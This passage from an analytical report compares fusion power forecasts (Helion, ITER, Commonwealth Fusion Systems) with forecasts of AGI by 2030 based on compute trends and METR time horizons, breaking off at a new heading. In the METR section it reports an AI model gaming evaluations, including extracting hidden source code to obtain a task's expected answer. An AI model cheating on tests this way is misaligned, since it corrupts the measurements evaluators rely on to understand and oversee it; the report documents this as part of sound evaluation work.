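That explanation isn't very convincing. Kirtley's article of August 2025 cites a published definition by the physicists Sam Wurzel and Scott Hsu, who compare the electricity a plant delivers to the grid with the electricity it uses to run the plasma. The article also says that Helion's main goal is "simply electricity production", so the company was already moving away from the stricter target a year before Neuhauser reported the change. Helion could reasonably argue that a prototype is for learning and doesn't need to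 produce a surplus, but it raised $500 million in 2021 with one as the stated goal.

The new goal is also much easier to reach. If Polaris lost 2.5 MJ in a pulse and recovered 0.1 MJ from fusion, it would have made electricity from fusion while still using 2.4 MJ more than it produced. Proving this could still be difficult. Helion plans to measure the energy in the capacitors before and after each pulse, then show that some of the recovered energy came from fusion and not from the circuit returning its own energy. A 0.1% error in measuring 50 MJ is 0.05 MJ, half of the fusion contribution in this example. Outsiders would need the detailed measurements to judge the claim.

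### Orion and the Microsoft contract

Helion has a contractual deadline for Orion, the power plant it is building at Malaga, Washington. The company announced in May 2023 that the plant would sell electricity to Microsoft (Helion, 2023). Jackie Siebens, its public affairs director, told a Senate committee in 2024 that the plant was on schedule (McKenzie, 2024). Helion (2025) repeated this when construction began at the site, and Kirtley was still promising power by 2028 in POWER Magazine's *Helion Announces Fusion Milestone, Moves Closer to Commercial Deployment*. Helion now describes the plant more cautiously in *The world's first fusion power plant*.

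| When | What Helion said about Orion | Source |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | "begin producing electricity by 2028", with at least 50 megawatts after a one-year ramp-up | Helion |
| September 2024 | "on track to have the first-ever commercially operating fusion plant in 2028" | McKenzie |
| July 2025 | "on track to deliver electricity from fusion to Microsoft by 2028" | Helion |
| February 2026 | "getting reliable power onto the grid by 2028" | POWER Magazine |
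| Summer 2026 | Full power no earlier than 2029 or 2030 | Neuhauser |
| Current website | "initial operations beginning in 2028" | Helion |

Siebens drew attention in the summer of 2026 by telling a fusion conference that "in no universe" would Orion be running at its full 50 megawatts in 2028. The 2023 plan already allowed a year to build up to full power, so a plant that started during 2028 would have reached 50 megawatts in 2029. Helion has made a more important change to its website, which no longer says that Orion will produce electricity by 2028. The company doesn't define "initial operations", which could mean running the machine while it uses more power than it makes.

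Starting the machine in 2028 looks possible. Polaris took about three years from its 2021 funding round to its first operation, and Orion has nearly three and a half years between the start of site work in July 2025 and the end of 2028. Construction of the generator building began in 2026, and in June Helion (2026) announced that it had obtained the state licences needed to handle radioactive materials at the plant. These licences concern safety and don't indicate whether Orion will generate a surplus.

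Selling power in 2028 would be much harder. Polaris has been running for about two years, and Helion has yet to announce any electricity from fusion. The company is also still designing Orion. It built a small test machine, Tiny Merge, to help with the design and planned to have it running by the end of summer 2026. GeekWire calculated that this would leave roughly two years to use the results. Kirtley told The Spokesman-Review that Helion was on track for 2028, but added, "I worry about it." Paul Wilson, who chairs the nuclear engineering department at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, said he would be surprised if Orion were routinely delivering electricity that year.

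The Microsoft contract is only weak evidence that Helion will succeed. The penalties for missing the deadline give Helion a reason to take the date seriously, but the companies haven't disclosed the amounts. Microsoft is risking little. It has contracts for about 40 gigawatts of clean energy, so Orion's 50 megawatts would add roughly 0.1%, and it says it will bring its own power to the area even if fusion fails. Tom Lyon, who studies corporate sustainability at the University of Michigan, called the deal "a remarkably clever new form of greenwashing". Andrew Holland, who heads the Fusion Industry Association, called it "a vote of confidence".

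Investors have also shown confidence in Helion, which raised $465 million in June 2026 at a valuation of $15.5 billion (Proctor, 2026, *Helion Announces $465-Million Funding Round to Support Fusion Energy*). It added $35 million in September, a week after Neuhauser's article (Stiffler, 2026, *Helion funding round grows to $500M amid uncertainty*). But a high valuation doesn't mean that investors expect Helion to meet its dates, or even to succeed. A company that has a 10% chance of being worth $155 billion and is otherwise worth nothing has an expected value of $15.5 billion. Neuhauser found that some investors who specialise in energy doubt the approach can work at all.

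### The physicists' objections

Slough argues that firing the plasma rings together so fast and then compressing them makes them violently unstable. They would suffer a "catastrophic" loss of the magnetic field that confines them before enough fusion could take place. Kirtley replies that Slough is using "dated" one-dimensional models that leave out the speed of the pulses, and that many instabilities don't have time to grow. Helion also says it makes the plasma longer and thinner, which helps keep it stable.

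The January results partly support Kirtley, since the plasma survived long enough to reach 150 million degrees and produce measurable fusion. They don't show how much of the magnetic field remained, or whether a hotter plasma would survive. Other specialists are more optimistic than Slough. Alan Hoffman, who has worked on fusion devices for more than 40 years and led earlier research on this type of plasma, reviewed the January results and said he continued to see the technology scaling. Measuring the magnetic field inside the plasma before and after compression would do a lot to resolve the disagreement.

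Slough is even more doubtful about helium-3. He considers the heat and confinement it requires physically implausible in Helion's design. The fuel is also extremely scarce. Helion plans to make it from tritium, which decays into helium-3 with a half-life of about 12 years, so less than 6% of a stock would turn into fuel each year. Fusing deuterium also produces some helium-3 directly, which would reduce the tritium needed.

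Karl Lackner of the Max Planck Institute for Plasma Physics and his colleagues object to a different assumption. In a 2023 paper, Kirtley and his colleague Richard Milroy projected energy gains that depended partly on the ions, the charged nuclei that fuse, staying far hotter than the surrounding electrons. Hot electrons don't fuse, but they radiate energy away and take up some of the pressure that the magnets can contain. However, ions and electrons constantly collide, which evens out their temperatures. Lackner's group argued in February 2026 that accounting for these collisions makes the requirements "much more demanding" than Helion's analysis suggests.

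Helion responds that the ions only have to stay hotter than the electrons long enough for the machine to produce fusion and recover the energy. This is a good answer if the pulse is much shorter than the time the temperatures take to even out. Outside physicists could check this if they had the plasma's density and the ion and electron temperatures throughout a pulse.

Timothée Nicolas, a French plasma physicist, concluded in a 2026 paper that a machine like Polaris probably wouldn't produce enough fusion energy to overcome its losses. He told Neuhauser that Helion's assumptions seemed "wrong by orders of magnitude", though he admits he is pessimistic about every fusion company's chances of producing electricity. Helion argues that its system recovers energy much more efficiently than historical estimates suggest.

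Better recovery can make up for a modest shortfall in fusion energy, but not for an error as large as Nicolas suspects. In the earlier example, Polaris needed 2.9 MJ of fusion energy to break even at 95% recovery. If it produced a hundredth of that, it would have to recover 99.95% of the input energy.

Helion publishes too little for outsiders to settle these arguments. Troy Carter, who directs the fusion energy division at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, thinks direct recovery would be a real advantage if it works, but says of the company, "They don't publish, and that's a stance they take." George Tynan, a fusion researcher at the University of California, San Diego, told The Spokesman-Review that he was sceptical because of the lack of transparency. Helion lists technical papers and talks on its website, but the only two with Polaris in their titles are about computer simulations and a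 measuring instrument.

### Altman's stake and the talks with OpenAI

Altman became Helion's chairman in 2015 and supplied three-quarters of the money it raised in 2021. This was his largest investment up to that time, according to Goodwin's *Helion Completes $500 Million Series E Financing* (2021). In the announcement that set the 2024 target, he called Helion "by far the most promising approach to fusion I've ever seen" and said that it had "a clear path to net electricity". He gave no date or probability of his own, but he was executive chairman of the company that set the date.

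He left the board in March 2026, which removed him from one side of the negotiations with OpenAI. But he kept his financial interest, so a large order from OpenAI could still increase his wealth. Thrive Capital and SoftBank have also invested in both companies. Thrive led Helion's June funding round, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

The 5 gigawatts reportedly under discussion for 2030 would take 100 plants the size of Orion, and Helion now says Orion may not reach full power until 2029 or 2030. On that schedule, Helion would have to build most of the other 99 plants before Orion had run at full power for a year.

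## Has fusion always been thirty years away?

Researchers have not consistently put fusion thirty years away. In the early 1990s they expected the first fusion power station in about 19 years. By the early 2000s they said 28 years, and by the early 2020s about 18. But for most of that period the expected date kept moving later, which is the point of the joke that fusion is thirty years away and always will be. The date stopped moving over the last decade of forecasts, although the evidence for this is thin.

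### What researchers have predicted since the 1980s

These figures come from *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?* by Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023). They searched academic databases for phrases such as "years away" and followed up references, which gave them 45 publications from 1985 to 2022. They recorded how many years away each publication put fusion, using the midpoint if it gave a range. They separated forecasts of the first demonstration plant to supply the grid from forecasts of the first commercial plant, judging from context where the text was unclear. Then they fitted a straight line to each group to see how the predicted wait changed with the year of publication.

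The slope of such a line is easy to misread. If a forecaster in year *t* expects to wait *W* years, the expected date is *t* + *W*. If the wait changes by *b* years for each year that passes, then the date moves by

10 × (1 + *b*) years per decade

The joke implies a slope of 0, because the wait never shrinks. If the predicted date stays the same, the slope is −1, because the wait shrinks by a year every year. Some people remember a worse record than the joke implies. Looking back on 60 years in plasma physics, Turchi (2022) recalls in *Fusion power's future* that the reactor was 10 years away when the research was 10 years old, 20 years away when it was 20 years old, and so on, which is a slope of +1.

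| Pattern | Slope (*b*) | Slippage per decade |
|---|---|---|
| A date that holds | −1 | None |
| First commercial plant (fitted line) | −0.43 | 5.7 years |
| First demonstration plant (fitted line) | −0.25 | 7.5 years |
| The joke | 0 | 10 years |
| Turchi's recollection | +1 | 20 years |

The paper's text at first swaps the two fitted slopes, giving −0.43 for first power and −0.25 for commercial plants. Its next sentence and its table give −0.25 for first power and −0.43 for commercial plants, as this report does.

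Takeda and colleagues rightly treat the negative slopes as a sign of progress, but the progress is slow. At a slope of −0.25, a wait of 17.8 years would take about 70 years to shrink to zero.

Neither line is statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for the demonstration plant, calculated from the paper's table, is −0.66 to +0.15. Assuming a straight-line trend, this is consistent with the joke but excludes a stable date. The interval for the commercial plant, −1.06 to +0.19, is consistent with both.

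Curves fit the forecasts better than straight lines, and the paper's headline figures come from the curve for demonstration plants. On that curve, the expected wait was 19.3 years in 1993, 28.3 years in 2003, 27.8 years in 2013 and 17.8 years in 2023. The paper does not give the dates these waits imply, which are about 2012, 2031, 2041 and 2041. The expected date therefore slipped by 19 years in the first decade, by almost 10 in the second, and not at all in the third.

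Before 2000, that curve rests on a single demonstration-plant forecast, a 1989 remark that fusion was "10 or 20 years away". The recent part is also a problem, because the curve is a parabola and falls ever more steeply. If it continued, the wait would reach zero in about 2031, a decade before the arrival date implied by the curve's wait in 2023.

Many of the forecasts are also just repetitions of the joke that fusion is always some fixed number of years away. Takeda and colleagues counted an author who repeated the joke as agreeing with its number, and about 11 of their 26 figures for commercial plants come from such repetitions. One is from a 2011 book that mentions the idea that fusion is always 50 years away only to dispel it. The usual number in these quotations fell from 50 before 2012 to 40 in the mid-2010s and 30 by the end of the decade, so part of the apparent progress towards a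 commercial plant is a change in the joke's wording.

Takeda, who co-founded a fusion engineering company, summed up the result for Gizmodo with "So, there is progress!" The paper is more careful. It says the search may have missed publications and that such statements often reflect scientists' opinions and biases more than technical assessment.

### ITER's start has been ten years away since 2006

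Forecasts for large projects are easier to check because the projects publish schedules. ITER is a fusion experiment that the European Union, the United States, China and four other members are building in southern France. It is a tokamak, a doughnut-shaped chamber in which magnets confine the plasma. Its main target is a scientific gain (Q) of at least 10, with 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating. It will not generate electricity.

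When the members signed ITER's founding agreement in 2006, CORDIS, the European Commission's research news service, expected the reactor to be operating in 2016 (*ITER parties sign agreement*). An early Physics World article gave about 2021 as the hoped-for date for full-power operation on deuterium and tritium. The project has since announced later dates (ITER, 2010; ITER, 2016; ITER, *Press Conference Summary*, 2024).

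| Schedule from | First operation | Years away | Deuterium and tritium | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 2016 | 10 | About 2021 | 15 |
| 2010 | November 2019 | 9 | March 2027 | 17 |
| 2016 | December 2025 | 9 | 2035 | 19 |
| 2024 | 2034 | 10 | 2039 | 15 |

Over 18 years, the date of first operation slipped by 18 years. This comparison is a little harsh because the milestone changed. The start planned for 2025 was a brief hydrogen test at less than 1% of the full electric current, after which engineers would have resumed assembling the machine. The start planned for 2034 uses a much more complete machine and leads straight into 27 months of research.

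Deuterium-tritium operation is a better measure, since it has meant roughly the same thing throughout. Its planned date slipped by 12 years between the 2010 and 2024 schedules, or about 8.6 years per decade. Since 2016 it has slipped more slowly, by four years in just under eight.

ITER attributes the latest delay partly to the pandemic, parts that were harder to make than expected, and defects that needed repair, and it concedes that some of the planning was "too optimistic". None of this was obvious in 2016, when the project completed all 19 of that year's milestones on time and on budget. The ITER Council had described the 2025 date as "challenging but technically achievable" in ITER's *It's now official* (2016), and it took the completed milestones as evidence that the project could keep to its new schedule. Four years later it was public knowledge that the date was out of reach.

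The project is again reporting good progress. ITER (2025) described it as somewhat ahead of the 2024 schedule and spending less than planned, and in July 2026 engineers installed the sixth of nine sections of the machine's core almost six months early (ITER, 2026). Installing a 1,100-tonne section is firmer evidence of progress than a list of milestones, but the whole machine still has to be made to work, and the official date for that is still 2034. UA.News' *EU unveils strategy for commercial fusion power plants by 2034* reports that the European Commission wants conditions to be right for building the first commercial plants by the same year, which means their designers would have to work without results from ITER.

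### Companies whose dates have passed

Private companies have promised fusion much sooner. Daniel Jassby, who worked on fusion experiments at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory for 25 years, writes that General Fusion, Helion, Lockheed and Tri Alpha Energy (now TAE Technologies) made promises between 2012 and 2014 to have commercial fusion power by dates ranging from 2018 to 2024.

Jassby is hostile to such companies, which he calls "voodoo fusion". He selected the ones he considered most notorious, so his list can't show what share of fusion companies overpromise. In a 2019 article, he also tracked promised dates through a technology website that repeated what promoters told it. He called this method "sketchy", and the exact dates may be unreliable.

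No company sells fusion power, so any promise to do so by 2024 has failed. In August 2026, the National Ignition Facility was still the only machine to have achieved even a Q above 1, according to Shankland (2026) in *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy*, an article on the Commonwealth Fusion Systems website.

Jassby also proposes a rule that the fewer neutrons a design has produced, the sooner its backers expect a working reactor. Most fusion reactions produce neutrons, so counting them shows how much fusion has taken place. The rule is partly a jibe, and the four companies Jassby picked are not a proper test of it. But a team that hasn't yet run into the later problems could plausibly leave no time for them in its schedule. Young companies also most need to attract investors, which could produce the same pattern.

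### Commonwealth Fusion Systems

Commonwealth Fusion Systems has kept closer to its original date. In March 2018 its chief executive, Bob Mumgaard, said the company could put fusion power "on the grid in 15 years", which would be 2033. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The Guardian view on fusion* (2018) quoted the promise and warned that it might be too optimistic. Eight years later the company still aims for the early 2030s. If that holds, this will be a rare fusion date that got a year closer each year (a slope of −1). But in July 2026 Mumgaard told POWER more loosely that the company would put commercial fusion on the grid "in the 2030s", which could mean as late as 2039.

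The schedule for SPARC, the company's demonstration machine, has slipped by about two years. In September 2021 MIT, the company's research partner, gave 2025 as the target for completing it. By early 2026 the company planned to switch it on in 2027.

In January 2026 its marketing chief, Joe Paluska, said SPARC was roughly 70% complete, and in late July Mumgaard put it at about 80%. At that pace, the remaining 20% would take about 13 more months, until around September 2027, which fits the target but leaves little room for delay. Both percentages are round numbers, and the last stages of building a complicated machine are often the slowest. Mumgaard gave no update on the completion date.

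The Los Angeles Times' *The 'Power Move'* (2026) quotes Paluska as saying that fusion is "actually two years away", not thirty. He meant switching on SPARC, whereas the joke is about power stations. The company calls SPARC's goal, a Q above 1, "net fusion energy", but it is much easier to reach than net electricity. ARC, a 400-megawatt plant that the company is developing in Virginia, is meant to supply power to the grid. Google has agreed to buy half its output.

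Outsiders can check the company's physics more easily than Helion's. In June 2026 Commonwealth Fusion Systems (2026) announced five peer-reviewed papers on ARC in the *Journal of Plasma Physics*. It says they validate the plant's physics, which is too strong a claim. Reviewers can check whether the calculations are sound and use the right data, but only a working machine can show whether the plasma behaves as calculated. SPARC is meant to test this.

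### When the industry expects power

The Fusion Industry Association, a trade group, regularly asks companies when they expect fusion to reach the grid. Most have said the 2030s since the first survey, which *Fusion industry predicts electricity generation by the 2030s* (Banks, 2021) reported. According to slides from the Fusion Industry Association (2024), 88% of respondents to the 2023 survey expected fusion power on the grid in the 2030s or before, and 84% expected it to be competitive on cost by then.

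The latest figure is lower than the one from 2023. Physics World's *Private investment in fusion firms jumps by $4.5bn* (2026) reports that 71% of 56 companies expect the first plant to deliver commercial electricity by the 2030s. The article says that confidence has grown, but only compared with 2021, when the share was just over two-thirds. The drop since 2023 may not mean that any company has become less confident, because the surveys may have worded the question differently and new companies have joined.

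A steady answer of "the 2030s" can also hide long delays, because a company that moved its date from 2031 to 2039 would still give it. The 2025 survey was more precise. *Fusion energy expected in early 2030s indicates survey* (Jones, 2025) reported that over half of 53 companies, or at least 27, expected to deliver power themselves in the early 2030s. A year later, only six companies had an agreement on a site, and five had agreed to sell power or made a similar commitment, according to World Nuclear News' *Fusion industry raised USD4.5 billion in past year, report says*. With so few agreements in place, many of the 27 will probably be late.

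These companies also name funding as their main short-term challenge, so they have a reason to give investors an early date. Specialists outside the industry tend to be more cautious. The Belfer Center's *Notes on the Recent Hype about Imminence of Commercial Fusion Energy* (2024), updated in January 2026, disputes that commercial fusion could arrive within even 10 to 20 years. Matthew Hole, a professor interviewed in Land and Climate's *Nuclear fusion will change the world*, argues that private companies are overpromising and expects some to go bankrupt.

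### Did fusion miss its dates for lack of money?

Defenders of fusion often reply that the early forecasts depended on money that governments never provided. The best evidence is the U.S. Energy Research and Development Administration's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976), which sets out five levels of effort and the date each might lead to a demonstration power plant. Costs are in 1978 dollars and cover the period from 1978 until the plant starts.

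| Level of effort | Demonstration plant | Total cost | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. Basic research at an arbitrary level | Possibly never | No total given | No average given |
| II. Projects wait until money is available | 2005 | $16.2 billion | $0.58 billion |
| III. Aggressive (the reference case) | 1998 | $15.5 billion | $0.74 billion |
| IV. Accelerated | 1993 | $14.8 billion | $0.92 billion |
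| V. Maximum effective effort | About 1990 | $20.1 billion | $1.55 billion |

Level IV was faster than level II and would have cost less in total, because the government would have paid for 12 fewer years of laboratories and staff. But it required more money each year, which the government never provided. The U.S. Department of Energy (1985) wrote that the goal of a working reactor by 2000 had guided funding until a few years earlier, but that there was now "less urgency". By 1990 the US had spent about $11 billion on fusion in that year's dollars, under a third of the total that the 1976 estimates implied for reaching a demonstration plant, and the nominal date for the plant was 2020, thirty years away.

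Five years later Congress gave the fusion programme 40% less than the department had requested, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program*. Congress also told the department to concentrate on the underlying science.

So it is unfair to count 1998 as a failed prediction, because the forecast was conditional on funding that never came. But this doesn't show that the money would have been enough. The 1976 planners said their dates also depended on results in physics and engineering. Even with level III funding, they expected a tokamak plant in 1995 if the results were good and in 2005 if they were disappointing. If the physics was poor, they gave no date and called for a reassessment. The reference case also included an experimental reactor that would make net electricity by the early 1990s, which no fusion machine has yet done.

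Lack of money is a weaker excuse for the more recent delays. ITER attributes missing its 2025 target mainly to problems with manufacturing, quality and planning. Commonwealth Fusion Systems raised $1.8 billion in 2021, but its SPARC project still slipped by about two years. Helion raised $500 million the same year to finish a prototype, which then missed its 2024 target for net electricity.

Private investment now offers a rough test of the defence. Fusion companies raised almost $4.5 billion in the year to the 2026 survey. US prices have risen about fivefold since 1978, so that is roughly $0.9 billion in the plan's 1978 dollars, about what level IV would have cost per year. The comparison overstates today's effort, because dozens of companies are dividing the money between competing designs and won't spend it all in one year. But they also start with fifty more years of research than the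 planners had in 1976.

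## Do trends in computing power and test results point to AGI by 2030?

If recent trends continue, AI will be able to complete software tasks that take a skilled person a year by about 2029 or 2030. Company leaders who predict AGI by then can therefore cite measured progress, while most fusion companies cannot. But nobody knows whether an AI that could do year-long software tasks would be AGI, and the growth in computing power behind the trend will be hard to sustain much beyond 2030.

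### More computing power and better ways to use it

Benjamin Todd sets out the case in *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, published in March 2025 and updated in October 2026. Its publisher, 80,000 Hours, gives career advice and encourages people to work on the risks of AI. Todd thinks the company leaders are too optimistic, but argues that AI has improved because companies keep putting more into it, and that they can continue until at least 2028.

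The largest input is training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, which has grown more than fourfold a year. Todd, drawing partly on data from the research group Epoch AI, breaks this down into a 2.5-fold annual increase in spending, a 1.3-fold increase in chip speed, and another 1.3-fold gain from adapting chips to AI (2.5 × 1.3 × 1.3 ≈ 4.2). He retrieved the Epoch figures in February 2025, so they describe the trend up to then.

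Better algorithms add to this. The compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years, or roughly threefold a year. Together, the two trends multiply "effective compute" by about 12 each year (4 × 3). The jump from GPT-2, which could barely stay on topic for a few paragraphs, to GPT-4 took about 300,000 times more effective compute. At twelvefold a year, another jump of that size would take just over five years, until about spring 2028, for a model trained entirely in this way. Todd concedes that this first stage of training has grown more slowly recently, as companies have found other uses for their chips.

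One of those uses is reinforcement learning. The company gives a model a problem with a checkable answer, such as a mathematics puzzle, and has it write out its reasoning. If the answer is right, training makes that kind of reasoning more likely. GPT-4 did only slightly better than guessing on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. OpenAI's o1, which used this method, scored 70% in 2024, about the same as people with PhDs in the relevant field.

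Companies can also let a model use more computation on each answer. OpenAI found that o1's accuracy on coding problems kept rising as it used up to 100 times more. In 2026 OpenAI's models generated more than 100 billion tokens (pieces of words) in solving one of the Millennium problems, seven famous problems in mathematics. Todd compares this to over 1,000 years of human thought. At the 300 tokens a minute he assumes, 100 billion tokens would take a person about 630 years without a break, or nearly 2,800 years at 2,000 working hours a year.

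The last input is agent tools, software that gives a model memory, access to other programs and a way to revise its plan after each step. Long tasks need very reliable steps, so modest gains in reliability can greatly increase the length of the tasks a model can complete. If errors are independent, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time has a 12% chance of completing 20 steps, but at 99% its chance is 82%. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the number of steps a model can complete with a given chance of success.

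### Why the pace is hard to sustain

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the leading AI chips, uses about half of its most advanced capacity for them. AI's share can therefore double only once, and after that supply can grow only as fast as TSMC builds factories. Those factories depend on machines from a single Dutch supplier, ASML. Todd thinks world chip production might grow by only 20% a year from 2029, while chips become 30% more efficient each year. Compute would then grow by 56% a year (1.2 × 1.3 = 1.56) instead of tripling. A ninefold increase, which takes two years at today's pace, would take about five.

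Money, electricity and the supply of researchers also set limits. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in March 2025, and the whole field can't keep growing that fast for long.

Todd concludes that either AI will become good enough by about 2028 to 2032 to pay for its own growth and help with AI research, or progress will slow. He therefore thinks AGI becomes less likely in any given year after that period. He gives a 40% chance to a fast scenario, in which AI has transformative effects within the next few years, and 30% to a slower one, in which this happens before 2036. The remaining 30% covers everything else, including much longer waits. He adds that these numbers can easily move by 25 percentage points depending on the day.

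The argument is weakest where it infers abilities from inputs, because nobody can calculate what a model with 300,000 times GPT-4's effective compute could do. Todd also expects researchers to find new sources of progress when old ones run out, as they did with reinforcement learning when gains from the first stage of training seemed to be slowing in 2024. That is plausible given how many people are looking, but one or two well-timed discoveries don't guarantee another.

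One way around this is to extrapolate how much customers will pay for AI. The leading AI developers' revenue is running at about $100 billion a year, and Todd suggests that systems earning $10 trillion a year would probably be close to AGI. If revenue tripled every year, it would reach that level in 4.2 years, around the end of 2030. If it kept growing at 2026's rate of 5.5 times a year, it would take 2.7 years, until mid-2029. But Todd says the $10 trillion figure is an order-of-magnitude guess, and companies could earn a great deal from AI that still needs people to direct it.

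### How METR measures a time horizon

The most widely used measure of AI's abilities over time comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes with a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method:

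1. METR assembles tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained and has a result that a computer can check.
2. It pays professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to do most of the tasks as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
3. It gives the AI the tools it needs and runs it six times on each task.
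4. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating and correct the scores.
5. METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the length of the task, and reads off where it crosses 50% or 80%.

The curve is a logistic regression on the logarithm of human time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes. For a task that takes a person *t* hours, the model's predicted chance of success can be written as

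1 / (1 + (*t*/*H*)^*b*)

Here *H* is the 50% horizon, and *b* measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is *H* divided by 4^(1/*b*). For a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours, *b* is about 0.84, and the same curve gives a 99% horizon of only about four minutes. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more short tasks, but the calculation shows how much the horizon depends on the reliability required.

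A horizon describes how difficult a task is, and AI agents usually work several times faster than people on tasks they can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, with signs of a faster pace from 2024.

The values below up to Claude Opus 4.6 come from *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). The GPT-6 Astra figure comes from METR's update of 20 November 2026, as reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

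| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Over 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week |

The recent figures are very uncertain. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks and few were left that could show its limit. That interval is consistent with doubling times of 2.1 to 4.8 months since o1, which measured 40 minutes. Mythos Preview exceeded 16 hours, the most the old set of tasks could measure reliably.

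Changing the tasks also changes the trend. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228, and its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. The set it introduced in November includes much longer tasks, but the human times for them are mostly estimates, because hardly anyone could afford to pay a sample of experts to spend months on the same test.

Cheating also complicates the test results. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR found that Sol's measured horizon depended heavily on how it detected and scored such attempts.

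These problems make any single figure doubtful, but they barely affect the overall trend. The figures rose from 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to a 40-hour week in under four years, an increase of almost 5,000 times. Even if the latest figure were three times too high, the increase would still be about 1,600 times.

### From three hours to a year

An 80% success rate is closer than 50% to what an employer would want. Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon* gives Mythos's 80% horizon as 3 hours and 6 minutes, or 3.1 hours. To extrapolate from this, let *D* be the doubling time in months. The wait for a longer horizon is

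*D* × log₂(target / 3.1)

Going from 3.1 hours to a working year of about 2,000 hours is a 645-fold increase, or 9.3 doublings. At one doubling every four months, that would take 37 months from April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

| Doubling time | One working month (167 hours) | One year (2,000 hours) | Three years (6,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | End of 2027 | January 2029 | July 2029 |
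| 4 months | March 2028 | May 2029 | End of 2029 |
| 5.5 months | November 2028 | July 2030 | April 2031 |
| 7 months | August 2029 | September 2031 | August 2032 |

The top row uses the latest rate from METR's November update, as Faisal reports it, and the bottom row uses the long-run rate from the 2025 paper. The middle rows come from the AI Futures Project. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his from 5.5 to 4.5 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, April 2026). Kokotajlo also cut the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

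The change in doubling time matters more than the change in the required horizon. Shortening the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 brings the date of a one-year horizon forward by 14 months. Lowering the requirement from three years to one brings the date forward by about 6 months at the faster rate and 9 months at the slower one. An error in the starting value matters least, since a starting horizon twice as long would bring the date forward by only one doubling time.

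GPT-6 Astra's result fits the four-month doubling trend. If its 50% horizon is 40 hours and the ratio between its 50% and 80% horizons is the same as in the example above (16 to 3.1), its 80% horizon is nearly 8 hours. Doubling that every four months from September 2026 again gives a one-year horizon in May 2029.

The largest uncertainty is whether the doubling time will stay constant. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the one-year horizon arrives in about May 2028. If each later doubling takes 10% more time instead, it arrives in about January 2031, more than two and a half years later.

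The trend could speed up or slow down. Some forecasters think an AI able to do month-long tasks would already have most of the skills it needs for year-long ones, so the last doublings would come quickly. AI could also speed up the research that produces the next models. On the other hand, the doubling time shortened in 2024, when companies began to expand reinforcement learning from a tiny share of training compute. Reinforcement learning now takes up more than half of that compute, according to 80,000 Hours, so it can grow only about as fast as the total. If its expansion caused the faster trend, the doubling time could lengthen again. That has not happened so far, as METR's latest update puts the doubling time at 3.6 months, but the slowdown in chip supply would also come just as the extrapolation approaches its target.

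### What horizon would amount to AGI?

Even a correct extrapolation wouldn't give a date for AGI, because no one knows what horizon AGI requires. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project acknowledged that it was unclear which horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder, a much narrower milestone than AGI, or whether any finite horizon would. For that reason it now also bases forecasts on revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers.

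A horizon is an average over tasks, and a model can fail at some of them every time. When GPT-5's measured horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, METR found that it always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest. An AI with a one-year horizon could likewise always fail at some kinds of work. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI covers every desk job, so one such weakness could keep that AI from counting as AGI.

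The choice of tasks can matter even more than their length. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would have a 50% horizon of years to decades on programming tasks that need few new ideas and whose results are easy to check, but a 90% horizon of only hours or days. If it is right, AI will reach a one-year horizon on some tasks well before anyone can reasonably call it AGI.

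METR's human times also come from people who are new to a task, like a contractor on the first day. An experienced employee already knows the company's code, customers and history, and can often do the same work much faster. METR has found that AI does worse on messier tasks, and that it performs substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic tests do.

The delay this implies depends on whether AI is only behind at messy work or is also improving at it more slowly. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked at other fields, including self-driving and computer use, and METR reports similar exponential trends at very different levels. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. If an AI's horizon on some kind of work is a hundredth of its horizon on software but doubles just as fast, the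 gap is 6.6 doublings, or 27 months at four months each. A one-year horizon would then come in August 2031 instead of May 2029. Slower doubling would delay it much further, and Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data on work inside OpenAI, that progress on that work is slower than the benchmark trend.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

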